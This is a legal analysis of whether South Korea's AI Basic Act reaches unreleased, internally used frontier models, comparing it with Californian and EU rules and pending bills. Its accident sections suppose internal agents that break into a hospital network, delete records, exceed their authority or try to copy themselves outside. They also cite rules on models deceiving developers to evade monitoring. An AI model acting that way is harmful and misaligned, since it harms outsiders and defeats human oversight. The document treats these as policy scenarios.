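The monitoring system should be easier to build for an internal agent than for a released model, because the company controls the computers, can record every action and can switch the agent off. But the people who monitor the agent may also depend on it for their work, and Article 32 does not require independent checks on them.

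### When the first submission is due

Article 32 sets no deadline for submitting results, but the September 2025 draft notice did. Baker Botts reports that developers would have had to submit them three months after "confirmation", one month after material changes or new risks, and seven days after serious incidents, with annual submissions after that. The firm does not explain in its summary what had to be confirmed, so it is unclear how the first deadline would have applied to an unreleased model.

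In the example, training ended in March, internal use began in April and the release followed in October. A three-month period would give these dates:

| Period starts with | First submission due |
|---|---|
| End of training | June |
| First internal use | July |
| Release to customers | January of the next year |

The period could start before training ends. If a run lasts six months at a steady speed and finishes at 2 × 10^26 FLOPs, it passes the threshold after three months. A company that confirmed this immediately would have to submit its results around the day training finished.

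"Confirmation" most likely meant the developer's own finding that its system had passed the threshold. According to BKL, the draft guideline from the same month explained when to assess cumulative computation. Article 32 also has no procedure for the ministry to confirm that a system is covered. On this reading, the time limit would start during training or soon after it, whether or not the system was released.

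The 2025 deadlines never became binding. When the ministry consulted on the notice again in August 2026, it was still a proposal for a new rule. The public account of that draft gives deadlines for reporting accidents but none for the first submission. A company with an unreleased covered system therefore has no fixed date for its first submission, but Article 32(1) still requires it to manage risks from the moment the duty applies.

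#### The exemption for internal use

BKL reports that the ministry's draft transparency guideline of September 2025 exempted systems "used exclusively for internal business purposes". BKL's summary of the draft safety guideline lists no such exemption.

The draft guideline's transparency exemption for systems used only internally slightly strengthens the case that the safety duty reaches internal agents. The exemption would be unnecessary if a company could never owe anything for such systems, so the officials who wrote it may have thought that an operator's duties could extend to them. They may equally have wanted to reassure companies about something the Act already implied, as guidelines often do, and this guideline was only a draft.

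In the Korean text of Article 32, the word "used" refers to the computation used for training. Chambers' *A Blueprint for AI Governance* paraphrases the article in English as placing the duty on operators "using AI systems" above the threshold. That wording would cover a company with an in-house agent, so it gives the argument that the duty reaches such a company more support than the Korean text does.

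### The draft notice on safety accidents

The most detailed public account of the August 2026 draft comes from the Business Software Alliance (BSA, 2026). The draft's definition of a safety accident covers AI failures and similar events that cause a risk to life, physical safety or basic rights to materialize, or that seriously harm public safety.

After an accident, the company must send the ministry three reports. The first is due within 24 hours of the company learning of the accident and must state that it happened. The second is due within seven days of the first and must describe the company's initial response. The third is due within 15 days of the first and must explain how the company dealt with the accident, including the cause, the extent of the damage, the follow-up measures (including removal of any remaining risk), and a plan to prevent a recurrence.

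If the company learns of an accident at 9 a.m. on 1 March and sends its first report exactly 24 hours later, the other two reports are due on 9 and 17 March. Both periods run from the first report, so a company that reports within an hour has slightly less time to investigate than one that waits the full 24 hours.

The ministry is not known to have adopted the notice, in this or any other form, by early December 2026. Until it does, the three deadlines are not binding, and companies have only the January guideline's advice on reporting incidents.

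Even an adopted notice could face a legal challenge, because Article 32 does not mention accident reports and BSA describes them as an additional duty. The ministry can argue that an accident report is one of the "results" that operators must submit. That seems a fair use of its delegated power, though a company could reply that "results" means a periodic account of its risk management, not an urgent alert.

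### When an internal agent harms outsiders

Suppose the coding agent, while looking for a software library, gets into a hospital's network and deletes patient records. The accident would endanger patients who have never heard of the agent. If the agent is a covered system, the company would have to report the accident.

Other cases are less clear:

| Event | Safety accident under the August draft? |
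|---|---|
| The agent publishes outsiders' personal data | Probably, since privacy is a basic right |
| The agent disrupts another company's sales | Unclear, since property is a basic right but the definition concerns harm to people |
| The agent deletes some of its own company's code | Probably not, unless this endangers someone |
| The agent tries to copy itself to an outside server and fails | Probably not, since no harm has occurred |
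| Thieves copy the model's weights | Probably not at first, since no AI failure caused the theft |

The word "failure" is also a problem because the Korean term BSA quotes, 장애 (*jangae*), usually refers to a malfunction or an outage. An agent that breaks into a server because this is the quickest way to finish its task may be doing exactly what its training led it to do. The draft adds 등 (*deung*), "or the like", which probably lets the ministry include such behavior. But Korean courts interpret burdensome rules strictly, so it would be safer to expressly mention actions beyond an agent's authority.

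The draft also does little to alert the ministry to warning signs. According to BSA, California's law on frontier AI counts a model's deception of its developer as a critical safety incident, even if nobody is hurt, when the model does it to evade control or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. In Korea, a company that caught its internal agent doing the same would probably not have to report anything until the agent harmed someone, though it would still have to consider the discovery in its risk assessment.

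### The industry's objections

BSA accepts that only serious accidents should require a report, but argues that the draft does not ensure this. The draft does not make clear whether harm to someone's "body" must be a physical injury, or how badly an accident must affect a basic right before it counts. Read literally, the first half of the accident definition has no minimum severity, so companies might report even inaccurate answers. The ministry would then have to search for the dangerous cases among many trivial ones.

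This is a good objection for a chatbot with millions of users, each of whom may receive a wrong answer, but it is weaker for an internal agent, which affects far fewer outsiders. BSA's proposal to limit the definitions to concrete harms such as death, serious injury or major property damage would also leave out some of the accidents that matter most here. For example, an agent that leaked millions of medical files might cause none of those harms. The EU definition that BSA cites is wider because it includes breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights.

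BSA also warns that the draft could encourage companies to assess fewer risks so that fewer events would count as accidents. But the draft defines risk by the possibility of harm, whether or not the company has identified it. A company that left a danger out of its assessment would still have to report a resulting accident and explain the omission.

The objection about timing is stronger. The draft starts the 24-hour period when the company learns of an accident, and BSA points out that this could mean when someone suspects it, has reasonable grounds to believe it, or confirms it. An alert in an agent's log, for example, may be a false alarm. BSA wants the period to start on confirmation, which would be clearer but would give companies a reason to investigate slowly. As a compromise, the period could start when the company has reasonable grounds to believe that an accident occurred.

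BSA compares the first deadline with those abroad:

| Rules | Usual deadline | Shorter deadlines |
|---|---|---|
| Korean draft notice | 24 hours for the first report | None |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | 15 days | 10 days for a possible death, 2 days for widespread violations or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| California's frontier AI law | 15 days | 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

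Korea's deadline for the first report is the shortest, although that report only has to announce the accident. The fifteen-day deadline for the final report is harder to defend, because a company may need longer to find out why a large model behaved as it did, and until it knows, it can hardly promise that the remaining risk is gone. BSA asks for the final report to be due as soon as practicable, with no fixed date.

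BSA also wants the ministry to specify who in the supply chain must report, because a developer may not hear about an accident at a customer's site. This problem does not arise with an internal agent, since the developer and the user are the same company. BSA further asks that companies be allowed to use established procedures for security incidents, such as the ISO/IEC 27035 standard. That seems sensible, since an agent that breaks into a network causes a security incident.

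The ministry is not known to have answered these objections publicly.

### How the ministry could learn of a model nobody outside has seen

The safety duty relies on developers to report to the ministry themselves. A company that believes its unreleased model is outside the Act will not submit the document from which the ministry would have learned that the model exists.

The company may itself reveal the model in a research paper or an announcement. An employee may complain to the ministry. The victim of an accident may also report it, since Korea's network security law requires online service providers to report intrusions to the ministry or its internet security agency within 24 hours. In the hospital example, though, the victim might know only that someone had entered its network, not that an AI agent was responsible.

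The ministry's best source of information on training compute may be the chips it pays for. 박 reports that the ministry's 2027 budget plan includes 3.85 trillion won to expand GPU servers. A developer that trains on government chips leaves a record of how many it used and for how long, which is enough to roughly estimate training compute. The ministry would have no such record for companies that own their clusters, and these companies are among the most likely to pass the threshold.

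The budget for AI safety and trust is much smaller, though it is 36% larger than in 2026. According to 박, it pays for safety testing, red teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses), measures against deepfakes, and ethics and impact assessments. None of these is designed to find models that their developers have not disclosed.

The ministry could ask companies about unreleased models in a survey under Article 38 of the Act, which provides for "fact-finding surveys" on AI in the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026) translation. It would not need to suspect a breach, but the Act has no fine for companies that do not answer. These surveys are different from the "fact-finding investigations" in Article 40, which can lead to orders.

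### Investigations and orders

Under Article 40 the ministry can investigate when it finds or suspects a breach of certain duties, including the safety duty, or when someone reports one. It can demand documents from an AI business operator, and its officials can enter the operator's premises and examine records. The Act does not provide for routine inspections of AI laboratories.

Korea's general law on administrative investigations normally requires officials to give seven days' written notice of a visit. A company could delete many of an agent's logs in that time. Officials may arrive without notice if they have reason to fear this, but they would need to know enough about the company to justify the fear.

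The investigation power also covers only AI business operators. A laboratory that has never provided AI to anyone could object that the ministry has no power to investigate it. A company that provides a chatbot to customers cannot make that objection, although it could dispute whether the ministry may ask about a model those customers have never used.

Under Article 40, the minister can order an operator to stop or correct a breach that an investigation has confirmed. A threat to safety alone is not enough, although the law firm Cooley describes the provision as a power to suspend a service that threatens safety. An internal agent can be dangerous even if its owner has followed every step of Article 32.

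For an unreleased model, the most likely order would require the company to complete a missing risk assessment or submit its results. It is less clear whether the ministry could order the company to switch the agent off, because the breach is the failure to manage risks and running the agent is not itself a breach. But if the company had done no risk management at all and the danger was serious, a temporary halt could be necessary to correct the breach. A permanent ban would be much harder to defend, because Korean administrative law requires such measures to be proportionate.

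The company could challenge the order in court, which may lead to the first ruling on whether the safety duty covers unreleased models. Filing the case would not automatically suspend the order, so the company would also have to ask the court for a stay.

### Which breaches carry a fine

A breach of Article 32 does not lead directly to a fine. Article 43 sets fines of up to 30 million won for three kinds of breach, and failing to manage risks is not one of them.

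| Breach | When a fine is possible |
|---|---|
| Not telling users in advance about AI (Article 31(1)) | Immediately |
| Not appointing a required local representative (Article 36) | Immediately |
| Not obeying a suspension or corrective order (Article 40) | Immediately |
| Not managing risks or accidents (Article 32(1)) | Only if the company then ignores an order |
| Not submitting results (Article 32(2)) | Only if the company then ignores an order |

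BKL's and Moon's accounts agree with this, and the International Trade Administration also mentions fines for failing to comply with an order. Cooley says that refusing a government inspection can lead to a fine too, but Article 43 as enacted does not include this. That is a significant gap for unreleased models, because without the company's own records, the ministry would have little evidence on which to base an order.

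A company that has never assessed its agent can therefore wait until the ministry finds out and issues an order, and it will be fined only if it disobeys. The same would be true of accident reports if the ministry adopts the draft notice, because filing a report a month late does not fall under any of Article 43's three headings.

The maximum fine is also small for a company that can train a covered system. It is roughly 20,000 dollars, which is what a cluster of 10,000 chips costs for one hour at a rental price of two dollars per chip per hour. Large companies may care more about the publicity or their chances in government programs than about the money.

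### The grace period

Officials said they might extend the grace period beyond January 2027, depending on international standards and market conditions, Asia News Network reported. In the meantime the ministry offers advice and education.

The ministry has kept an exception for grave cases, such as accidents that kill people or serious violations of human rights. An internal agent that caused deaths outside the company could therefore prompt an investigation even now, but a company that had only failed to assess its agent would almost certainly not face one. In September 2025, the Asia Business Daily also listed "exceptions to fact-finding investigations" among the ministry's plans, but separately from the grace period.

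The Act remains in force during the grace period. A court hearing a claim for damages could consider whether a company had complied with Article 32. When the period ends, the ministry could investigate a company that still has no risk assessment for a covered system.

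## The national defense exclusion and developers outside Korea

Article 4(2) of the Act excludes certain AI for national defense and national security, and Article 4(1) extends the Act to some conduct abroad. Both provisions matter for unreleased models because a military model may never be released publicly, and a Korean company can train a model on chips rented in another country.

### What Article 4(2) excludes

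The Act does not apply to 국방 또는 국가안보 목적으로만 개발·이용되는 인공지능, roughly "AI developed/used only for the purpose of national defense or national security", if a presidential decree specifies it.

Translators disagree about whether "and" or "or" joins the two verbs. Kang translates the phrase as AI "developed or used solely" for these purposes. *South Korea's New AI Framework Act*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, a US data policy think tank, uses "developed and deployed exclusively". The Korean text joins the verbs with a raised dot, which can mean either. "Only" more clearly limits both verbs, because the Korean particle for it (*man*) is attached to "purpose".

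The most sensible reading is that the exclusion applies only if defense or security has been the AI's sole purpose at every stage it has reached so far. Taken literally, each translation leads to an odd result. With "or", a model developed for the army would stay outside the Act even after its maker started selling it to the public, while with "and", a finished military model would be inside the Act until someone used it.

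A military purpose alone does not exclude AI from the Act, however, because the AI must also belong to the class that the President specifies by decree. Chambers' summary of the September 2025 draft decree does not list the class or name an official who decides whether a model belongs to it, so a developer needs to check the decree itself. If the decree describes the class by purpose, the developer can first judge for itself whether its model qualifies. If an agency has to designate each system, the Act covers a model until the agency designates it.

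The exclusion applies to AI rather than to companies, so an arms manufacturer that also sells a chatbot can still be an AI business operator for the chatbot. The exclusion also does not depend on risk, so a civilian model does not qualify just because it could endanger national security.

APC (2025), an international network of civil society groups, lists the exclusion among the main controversies over the Act. The government also sees a gap, but wants to fill it with a separate law. In September 2026 the presidential AI strategy committee promised to support the early passage of a Defense AI Act (박, 2026, *국가AI전략위, AI 보안 전면화·국방 특화 AI 등 성과 낸다*). In November the committee made closing the legislative gap in defense and security one of its four principles for AI legislation (박, 2026, *기본법 우선 등 'AI 입법 프레임워크' 나왔다…AI전략위, 7개 TF 신설*). According to 김, defense is an exception to the committee's general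 preference for amending existing laws.

### Three models with military users

| Model | Does it leave the Act? | From when? |
|---|---|---|
| Built for the military alone | Yes, if it belongs to the decree's class | Probably from the start of development |
| General research model, later adapted for the military | The adapted version may, but the original does not | When work on the military version starts |
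| Commercial model that the military also uses | No | Never, while it has civilian uses |

For a model built only for the military, the exclusion matters most when the contractor delivers the model. Before then, a contractor that has never provided AI to anyone is not an operator, even without the exclusion. Delivering the model to the armed forces counts as providing AI, so without the exclusion the contractor would become a development business operator. The contractor could later lose the exclusion, for example by using the same model to write software for an airline.

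The research model is the hardest of the three to classify because the Act has no test for whether a military copy of a general model counts as developed only for defense. Suppose a laboratory trains a general model, keeps it in-house, and two years later fine-tunes a copy to analyze satellite images for the army. The laboratory can argue that the copy is a separate AI, developed only for defense. The ministry could reply that most of the copy's abilities come from its general training, which had no military purpose.

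The laboratory is in a worse position if it gives the army the original model unchanged, because it has then developed and provided AI that was not developed only for defense. The transfer could therefore bring the laboratory under the Act, even though the model involved no duties while it stayed in the laboratory. Kang's "or" would avoid this result as long as the army was the only user, so the disagreement between the translations affects whether the Act applies here.

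The commercial model is a much simpler case, because the word "only" keeps it outside the exclusion. A copy that the supplier adapts for a closed military network might qualify separately, but the version for civilian customers would not. The EU's AI Act addresses such mixed cases more directly, because its defense exclusion applies "in so far as" a system has an exclusively military, defense or security purpose. The Korean text has no such wording, so a supplier has to show that the military version is a separate AI.

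### An argument from the exclusion

The exclusion somewhat supports the view that the Act covers unreleased models. An exception normally removes something the rule would otherwise cover. Since Article 4(2) mentions AI developed for defense, lawmakers may have thought the Act otherwise applied to AI that is developed but not released.

A comparison with the EU strengthens this argument. Park writes that Korea modeled the Act on the EU's, but the EU's defense exclusion refers to placing systems on the market, putting them into service and using them. It does not mention developing them, so the reference to development appears to be a Korean addition. The addition may have been deliberate, since 양 found the exclusion among the issues in the committee minutes.

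There is a simpler explanation for the addition, though. Article 4(2) excludes military projects from the whole Act, and much of the Act applies whether or not anyone is an operator. Article 13, for instance, provides for support for developing AI technology. To exclude military projects from such provisions too, the drafters had to mention development, whatever they thought about the duties in Articles 31 to 36.

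Lawmakers also write exclusions to remove doubt about things the rule probably does not cover. The internal-use exemption in the September 2025 drafts is a likely example, since the transparency duties already applied only when something was provided. Given the Act's drafting errors, a court should also be slow to assume that every word in Article 4(2) has a separate effect.

Even if lawmakers believed that the Act covered development alone, an exclusion only removes AI from the Act's scope, so it cannot widen the definition of an operator, which requires a party to provide AI as well as develop it. The argument therefore fails for a laboratory that develops AI but does not provide it.

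The exclusion supports coverage slightly more strongly when a company already sells AI, because the dispute is then about whether the company's status as an operator extends to its unreleased models. Article 4(2) suggests that AI still in development is part of the Act's subject matter. But it also sets the Act's coverage separately for each AI, which fits the view that a company can be an operator for one model and not for another. On balance, the exclusion hardly changes the answer for such a company.

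### No exclusion for research

The Act appears to have no general exclusion for scientific research. Article 4 has two paragraphs, one on conduct abroad and one on defense and security, and neither mentions research. Kang's account of the Act's scope and exemptions lists only the defense exclusion. No other article heading in the Ministry of Science and ICT's contents list for the Act as amended in January 2026 suggests an exclusion. The articles on research institutes are part of the provisions on supporting the industry.

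A developer therefore cannot avoid the Act just by showing that it built a model for research. A university that regularly publishes its models' weights has to argue that it does not meet some part of the operator definition, such as the link to the AI industry. A court is unlikely to create a research exclusion, because lawmakers wrote one for defense and could have written one for research.

The Act's lack of a research exclusion does not prove that its duties apply to research models. A laboratory that never provides its models is not an operator, so the Act does not need to exempt it. The EU has a research exclusion even though its definition of a provider also depends on supplying AI, so such exclusions can be precautionary. Korean drafters may have considered a research exclusion unnecessary, or they may not have thought about research at all.

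The lack of a written research exclusion in the Korean Act matters more once a laboratory starts selling something. Such an exclusion would continue to protect the laboratory's unreleased research models, whatever else it sold. Without one, the laboratory has to rely on the less certain argument that it is an operator only for the AI it provides.

### Conduct outside Korea

Under Article 4(1), the Act also applies to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or users in Korea. The Telecommunications Business Act, which the same ministry administers, has an almost identical clause. The drafters may have taken the wording from there, since the ministry's AI policy staff belong to the part of the ministry that, according to Park, grew out of a telecoms regulator.

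The clause extends the Act to foreign conduct and does not limit how the Act applies within Korea. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparative table EU AI Act South Korea AI Framework Act* (2025) could suggest otherwise, because it describes the Act as covering activities in Korea and abroad "as long as they have an impact" on the Korean market or users. If that condition applied to conduct in Korea, a company in Seoul could argue that the Act did not cover its unreleased model because the model affected no market. The Korean wording, "even if" the conduct took place abroad, does not support this argument.

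It is less clear how large the effect must be. In its longer analysis, the Future of Privacy Forum suggests that an indirect impact on the Korean market may be enough, even if nobody has placed the AI system on that market. It considers this a new approach that could give the Act a broader reach than the EU's AI Act.

Korean competition law gives a reason to doubt such a broad reading. It also applies to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market, but the Supreme Court held in 2014, in cases about an air cargo cartel, that this covers only direct, substantial and reasonably foreseeable effects. The court could treat AI differently, but without some limit the clause would cover almost anything. For example, a US laboratory's announcement of a powerful in-house model might move the share prices of Korean chip makers, and it would be strange if that alone subjected the model to Korean law.

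#### A foreign laboratory's unreleased model

A foreign laboratory that has released nothing is outside the Act for two separate reasons. It is not an operator, because it does not provide AI, and its in-house work has no direct effect on the Korean market or on users in Korea. Even if the work had such an effect, the laboratory would still be outside the Act, because Article 4(1) extends the Act's existing duties to conduct abroad but does not create new ones.

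The more realistic case is a US company that sells a chatbot to Koreans and keeps a stronger model for its own engineers. The company is an operator for the chatbot. For the stronger model, it can make every argument a Korean company could, and can also argue that training and using the model in California does not affect Korea.

This argument is good but incomplete. If the company's engineers use the stronger model to write the chatbot's code or train its next version, Korean users will eventually notice the results. Under the Future of Privacy Forum's reading, that might be enough for the Act to reach the stronger model. Under the competition-law test, the effect would probably come from the chatbot, which the Act already covers, and only indirectly from the model behind it.

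An accident would not necessarily bring the model under the Act either. If the company's internal agent deleted a Korean hospital's patient records, the patients would suffer, but they are "affected persons" rather than users, and Article 4(1) mentions only the market and users. The ministry would have to argue that disrupting a hospital affects the Korean market. That is plausible for a large attack, but the company would still have to qualify as an operator with respect to the agent.

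A company may also release a model in the United States and block access from Korea. The model then counts as released, because the definition of an operator does not require the recipients to be in Korea. Whether the Act applies depends almost entirely on Article 4(1), and an effective block would be strong evidence that the release does not affect Korean users.

The ministry would have trouble investigating any of these models, because its officials cannot use a Korean statute to search an office in California. Some foreign operators must appoint a local representative, which gives the ministry a contact in Korea. Kang notes that the representative's tasks include submitting the results of the operator's safety work. The law treats the representative's violations in these tasks as the operator's own. But a laboratory without Korean customers is unlikely to have to appoint a representative.

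#### A Korean company that trains overseas

A Korean company gains little by moving a training run abroad. If its engineers in Seoul plan, start and monitor a run on rented chips in Texas, much of the relevant conduct takes place in Korea, and the ministry may not need to rely on Article 4(1). The training-compute threshold does not depend on where the chips are, so a run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOPs passes it in either place. If the company's staff in Korea then use the model as an internal agent, that use is also conduct in Korea.

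Training overseas does not create duties either, since the definition of an operator does not depend on where the training takes place.

The answer can change if a foreign subsidiary trains the model, because the subsidiary is a separate corporation. As long as it keeps the model to itself, it provides nothing, and its work has no direct effect on Korea. If it gives its parent company in Seoul access to the model, it has probably provided AI to a user in Korea, which would satisfy both the operator definition and Article 4(1). A group that sets up a foreign subsidiary to keep a model outside the Act could therefore create an operator that would not have existed if the parent had trained the model itself.

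## Legal changes that would reach unreleased models

The doubt about unreleased models comes from a few words in Articles 2(7) and 32, so the National Assembly could resolve it with a short amendment. California and the European Union have written rules that apply before release. California's duties can apply to a model that nobody outside the company ever uses, while the EU's duties for general-purpose models mostly depend on a release.

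### California: duties that start with training

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act applies to a "frontier developer", a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model". A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 operations. The definition does not require customers, so a laboratory that has never released anything can become a frontier developer when it starts a large enough training run.

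The law uses the word "deploy" for release and defines it as to "make a frontier model available to a third party". Some duties, such as publishing a transparency report on a new model, apply only when a developer deploys a model. Giving outsiders access mainly to develop or evaluate the model does not count as deployment. Korean developers who use outside testers have no such clause to rely on.

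The rules on internal use bind only large frontier developers, which had revenue of more than 500 million dollars in the previous year, counting their affiliates. Each must publish a safety framework and follow it. Among other things, the framework must describe how the company:

- reviews risks and safeguards when deciding to "deploy a frontier model or use it extensively internally",
- secures "unreleased model weights" against tampering and theft,
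- manages "catastrophic risk resulting from the internal use of its frontier models", including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

A large developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The state can therefore learn about a risky in-house model from a routine filing, whereas the Korean ministry may have to wait for an accident or a complaint. California's maximum penalty is one million dollars per violation, about fifty times the Korean fine.

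The California rules also have gaps. "Catastrophic risk" means, roughly, a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than a billion dollars in damage, so an agent that deleted one hospital's records might not qualify. The law does not define "extensively". The internal-use rules do not apply to an independent laboratory with little revenue, though it must still report critical safety incidents. They would apply to a laboratory owned by a large conglomerate, because its affiliates' revenue counts.

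### The EU: release for models, own use for some systems

The EU's AI Act applies to providers "placing on the market" general-purpose AI models. Placing a model on the market means the "first making available" of it in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, paid or free. A company that keeps a model to itself has not placed it on the market.

Article 2(6) excludes AI that a developer builds and puts into service for the "sole purpose of scientific research and development", so a research tool can stay outside the law permanently. Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity" before AI reaches the market or goes into service, apart from tests in real-world conditions. This exclusion covers work on a future product only until its launch.

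The EU's law also applies to "putting into service" an AI system, though not a model, and this includes supply "for own use". A retailer that builds a hiring tool only for its own recruitment is therefore a provider under the EU's law and must meet the requirements for high-risk systems once they apply. On the ministry's reading, the same retailer would have none of the high-impact duties in Korea. The own-use rule matters less for a coding agent, which would not normally be high-risk.

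Recital 97 of the EU's law makes it less clear whether the law covers internal agents. It says that if a company builds its own general-purpose model into a system that it puts into service, the model should count as placed on the market. It exempts models used for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. An agent that sorts a company's invoices fits this exemption. But an agent that writes most of the code for the company's chatbot might be essential to that product, and the duties for models could then apply without a release. The company would have good grounds to object, because a recital helps to interpret a law but cannot create a duty.

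The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models covers the period before release in more detail. Under its safety and security chapter, developers of the most capable models should assess and reduce risks "along the entire model lifecycle", with lighter evaluations at set points during development. The European Commission's guidelines start the lifecycle at the large pre-training run. The code is voluntary, but providers who do not use it may find it harder to prove compliance, according to Korea AISI's *EU 인공지능법 범용인공지능(GPAI) 실천강령(CoP) 한글 안내서 발간* (2026), which announces a Korean guide to the code.

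The code does not change who has duties under the EU's law. A developer that plans to sell a model in the EU has work to do during training, but one that never places the model on the market is not its provider. This resembles the narrower reading of "lifecycle" in Korea's Article 32. Korea AISI hopes its guide will also help align the AI Basic Act with international rules, so some of the code's measures may appear in Korean guidance.

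The table shows how both laws would apply to the earlier example, in which a company trains a large model, uses it as a coding agent and later releases it, if the company is a large developer under California's law and plans to sell the model in the EU.

| Stage | California | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The company is already a frontier developer | It must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will reach 10^25 FLOPs |
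| Engineers use the model | It must follow its published procedure for extensive internal use | Internal use alone probably adds no duty |
| Customers receive the model | It must publish a transparency report | All duties for the model apply |
| The company cancels the release | The internal-use rules still apply | The duties for models probably no longer apply |

### Four ways to change the Korean wording

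Korean lawmakers could explicitly include unreleased models in the law or exclude them. The table assumes that the model is a covered system and that the company in the last column also sells a chatbot.

| Change | Laboratory that releases nothing | Company with a stronger in-house model |
|---|---|---|
| Article 2(7): "develops *or* provides" AI | Safety duty applies | Safety duty applies to the in-house model |
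| Article 32: "whether or not the operator provides the system" | No duty, as it is not an operator | Safety duty applies to the in-house model |
| Article 32: "anyone who trains" a system above the threshold | Safety duty applies | Safety duty applies to the in-house model |
| Article 32: a system "that the operator provides" | No duty | No duty until release |

Changing "and" to "or" in the definition would turn many companies that build AI for their own use into operators. The practical effect would be limited, because the transparency and high-impact duties would still apply only to operators that provide AI to others. The new operators would mainly be subject to the ministry's power to investigate and, if they had a covered system, the safety duty.

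The "anyone who trains" wording is the closest to California's and does not change the definition of an operator. It would need a matching change to Article 40, because the ministry's powers to investigate and issue orders cover only operators. Without that change, the ministry could not enforce the duty against laboratories that are not operators.

The ministry cannot make these extensions through the decree or its notice on the safety duty, since neither can impose the duty on someone the Act does not cover. Exempting unreleased models would be easier, because the decree already narrows the safety duty with conditions on technology and risk, and the President could try to add a release condition in the same way.

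No Korean proposal is known to contain any of these four changes. Several proposals would nevertheless affect unreleased models.

### The bills in the National Assembly

Lawmakers introduced nine bills to amend the Act between 22 June and 3 August 2026. 안 reported that on 7 August, two were open for public comment and seven were before the science and ICT committee. By early December, there was no public sign that the Assembly had passed either of the two bills most relevant to unreleased models.

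#### Designating high-risk models

Kim Sung-won of the People Power Party and nine other lawmakers introduced a bill on 3 August that would let the state designate and manage high-risk AI models. According to 안, it covers models that could seriously endanger national security or public safety. The sponsors argue that the current Act has only general rules on high-impact AI and lacks a proper system for managing dangerous models and responding to cyber threats.

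Of the published proposals, this bill is the most likely to reach an unreleased model. As 안 describes it, the bill's test concerns the danger a model poses, and a model can be dangerous before anyone outside the company uses it. The bill also refers to models, so a developer could not object that its model was not yet part of a system. If the bill has no compute threshold, the state could designate a model trained with 10^25 FLOPs, which the safety duty does not cover.

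The bill would reach unreleased models only if its duties fell on whoever develops or holds a designated model. If they fell on AI business operators, a laboratory that provides nothing to others could have a designated model and still have no duties. The bill would also need a reporting rule, because the state cannot designate a model it does not know about. For instance, the rule could require developers to notify the ministry when they start a very large training run.

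#### Limits on what agents may do

Kim Hyun of the Democratic Party and eleven others proposed the bill on AI agents on 25 June. It would impose duties to limit an agent's authority in advance and manage the risks of its outside links. These duties suit an internal coding agent very well, because the company decides which accounts and servers the agent can reach and can do so before the agent starts work. But the bill, as 안 summarizes it, places the duties on "operators" (사업자). If this term has the same meaning as in the current Act, a laboratory with no outside users would remain exempt however much authority it gave its agents. If a company sells one product and runs a different agent internally, the old dispute over whether operator status extends to the internal agent would return. Applying the duties to anyone who "provides or uses" an agent would avoid both problems, although it would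 also cover every business that bought an agent for its own office.

#### Two bills on AI at work

A bill that Chae Hyun-il and eleven others introduced on 21 July shows how lawmakers can cover internal use. The bill would require public bodies to conduct a security review before using AI, control what the AI can access, and take measures against leaks of public data. These duties depend on using AI, so they would cover an agent that works only inside a government office, but they would not apply to a private laboratory.

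Korea has already passed one law of this kind. Park notes that, from 28 February 2027, the Act on Promotion of AI and Data-Based Administration will require public bodies that deploy AI to assess its impact. Such duties can therefore be drafted, and the harder decision is whether to extend them to private companies.

By contrast, a bill from Jeon Jong-deok of the Progressive Party and ten others would widen the definition of high-impact AI to include systems that strongly influence job assignments and personnel management. Many employers use such systems only on their own staff. An employer that built its own system would still have no duties under Articles 33 to 35, like the retailer with its in-house hiring tool, because those duties don't depend only on whether a system is high-impact.

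### The ministry's study group

The ministry's amendment may matter more than any single bill. Its study group, set up in late March 2026, has about 50 members in three divisions, one for academics and legal specialists, one for industry, and one for civil society. In September a smaller working group began turning the discussions into draft articles, 이 reported. It is also looking at AI agents and the main issues in the pending bills. The National Information Society Agency, which published the guideline that excludes internal use, does the staff work.

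BSA expects the study group to review the compute threshold, whether the safety duty applies to models or systems, and who owes the duty. The first two would affect how many models the duty covers and when it starts. Only the third could determine whether the duty applies to unreleased models.

In its submission, BSA defines an AI deployer as an entity that uses an AI system, whether it developed the system internally or obtained it from someone else. If the Act adopted this definition and gave deployers some of the safety duty, it would cover a company running its own unreleased model as an agent. BSA may not intend this, since it proposed the definition to divide responsibility between suppliers and their customers and does not discuss internal agents.

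The presidential AI strategy council has asked for amendments that point partly in the same direction. As Park lists them, they would:

- protect "affected persons" instead of users,
- divide duties more clearly among developers, distributors and deployers,
- clarify how far developers are responsible for what happens further down the supply chain,
- improve the transparency rules.

None of these items mentions unreleased models. Protecting affected persons would weaken the argument that the Act has no purpose where there are no users, but it would not by itself make a laboratory an operator. A new deployer category could bring the bank that screens loans with its own AI under the Act, if the category included deployers that built their own AI. Park would at first limit the duty to assess impacts to public-sector deployers, which would exclude the bank.

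The ministry planned to pursue its changes in the fourth quarter of 2026. An official at the agency told 이 that the working group might write two or more versions of an article where the divisions sharply disagreed. No draft from the group was known to be public by early December. The ministry has also started revising its guideline on high-impact AI, according to Seoul Shinmun's *생명·안전 침해 땐 'AI 책임' 부과* (2026). However, a revised guideline could not bring a laboratory within the Act.

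### Licenses for researchers

ETnews's *연구개발자엔 면허증, AI엔 번호판* (2026) reports that Yoon Hye-sun, a law professor at Hanyang University, presented a more radical idea at a government strategy meeting on 25 November 2026. Yoon proposed graded licenses for people who research and develop AI, and identifiers, like car number plates, for AI that acts autonomously. Yoon argued that reviewing products before launch is not enough to manage the risks of autonomous behavior and does not make clear who is responsible after an accident.

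A license for researchers would apply before any release, because it would cover the research itself. An identifier could apply to an internal agent as soon as it interacted with outside systems, and would help a hospital find out whose agent had entered its network. The proposal has no legal force, and licensing would burden small research teams far more than a rule limited to the largest models would.

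### Should the Act cover internal use?

The current wording gives companies a reason to keep their most capable models in-house. A company that releases a covered system must manage the system's risks and submit the results, while a company that uses the same system only for its own work can argue that it has neither duty. An agent used internally may also get more access to code and servers than any customer would give it.

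Industry's own principle for dividing responsibility also supports covering internal agents. BSA argues that each company should answer only for risks it can know about and control. With an internal agent, one company trained the model, chose its permissions and holds all the records, so no supplier or customer is better placed to know about and control the risks.

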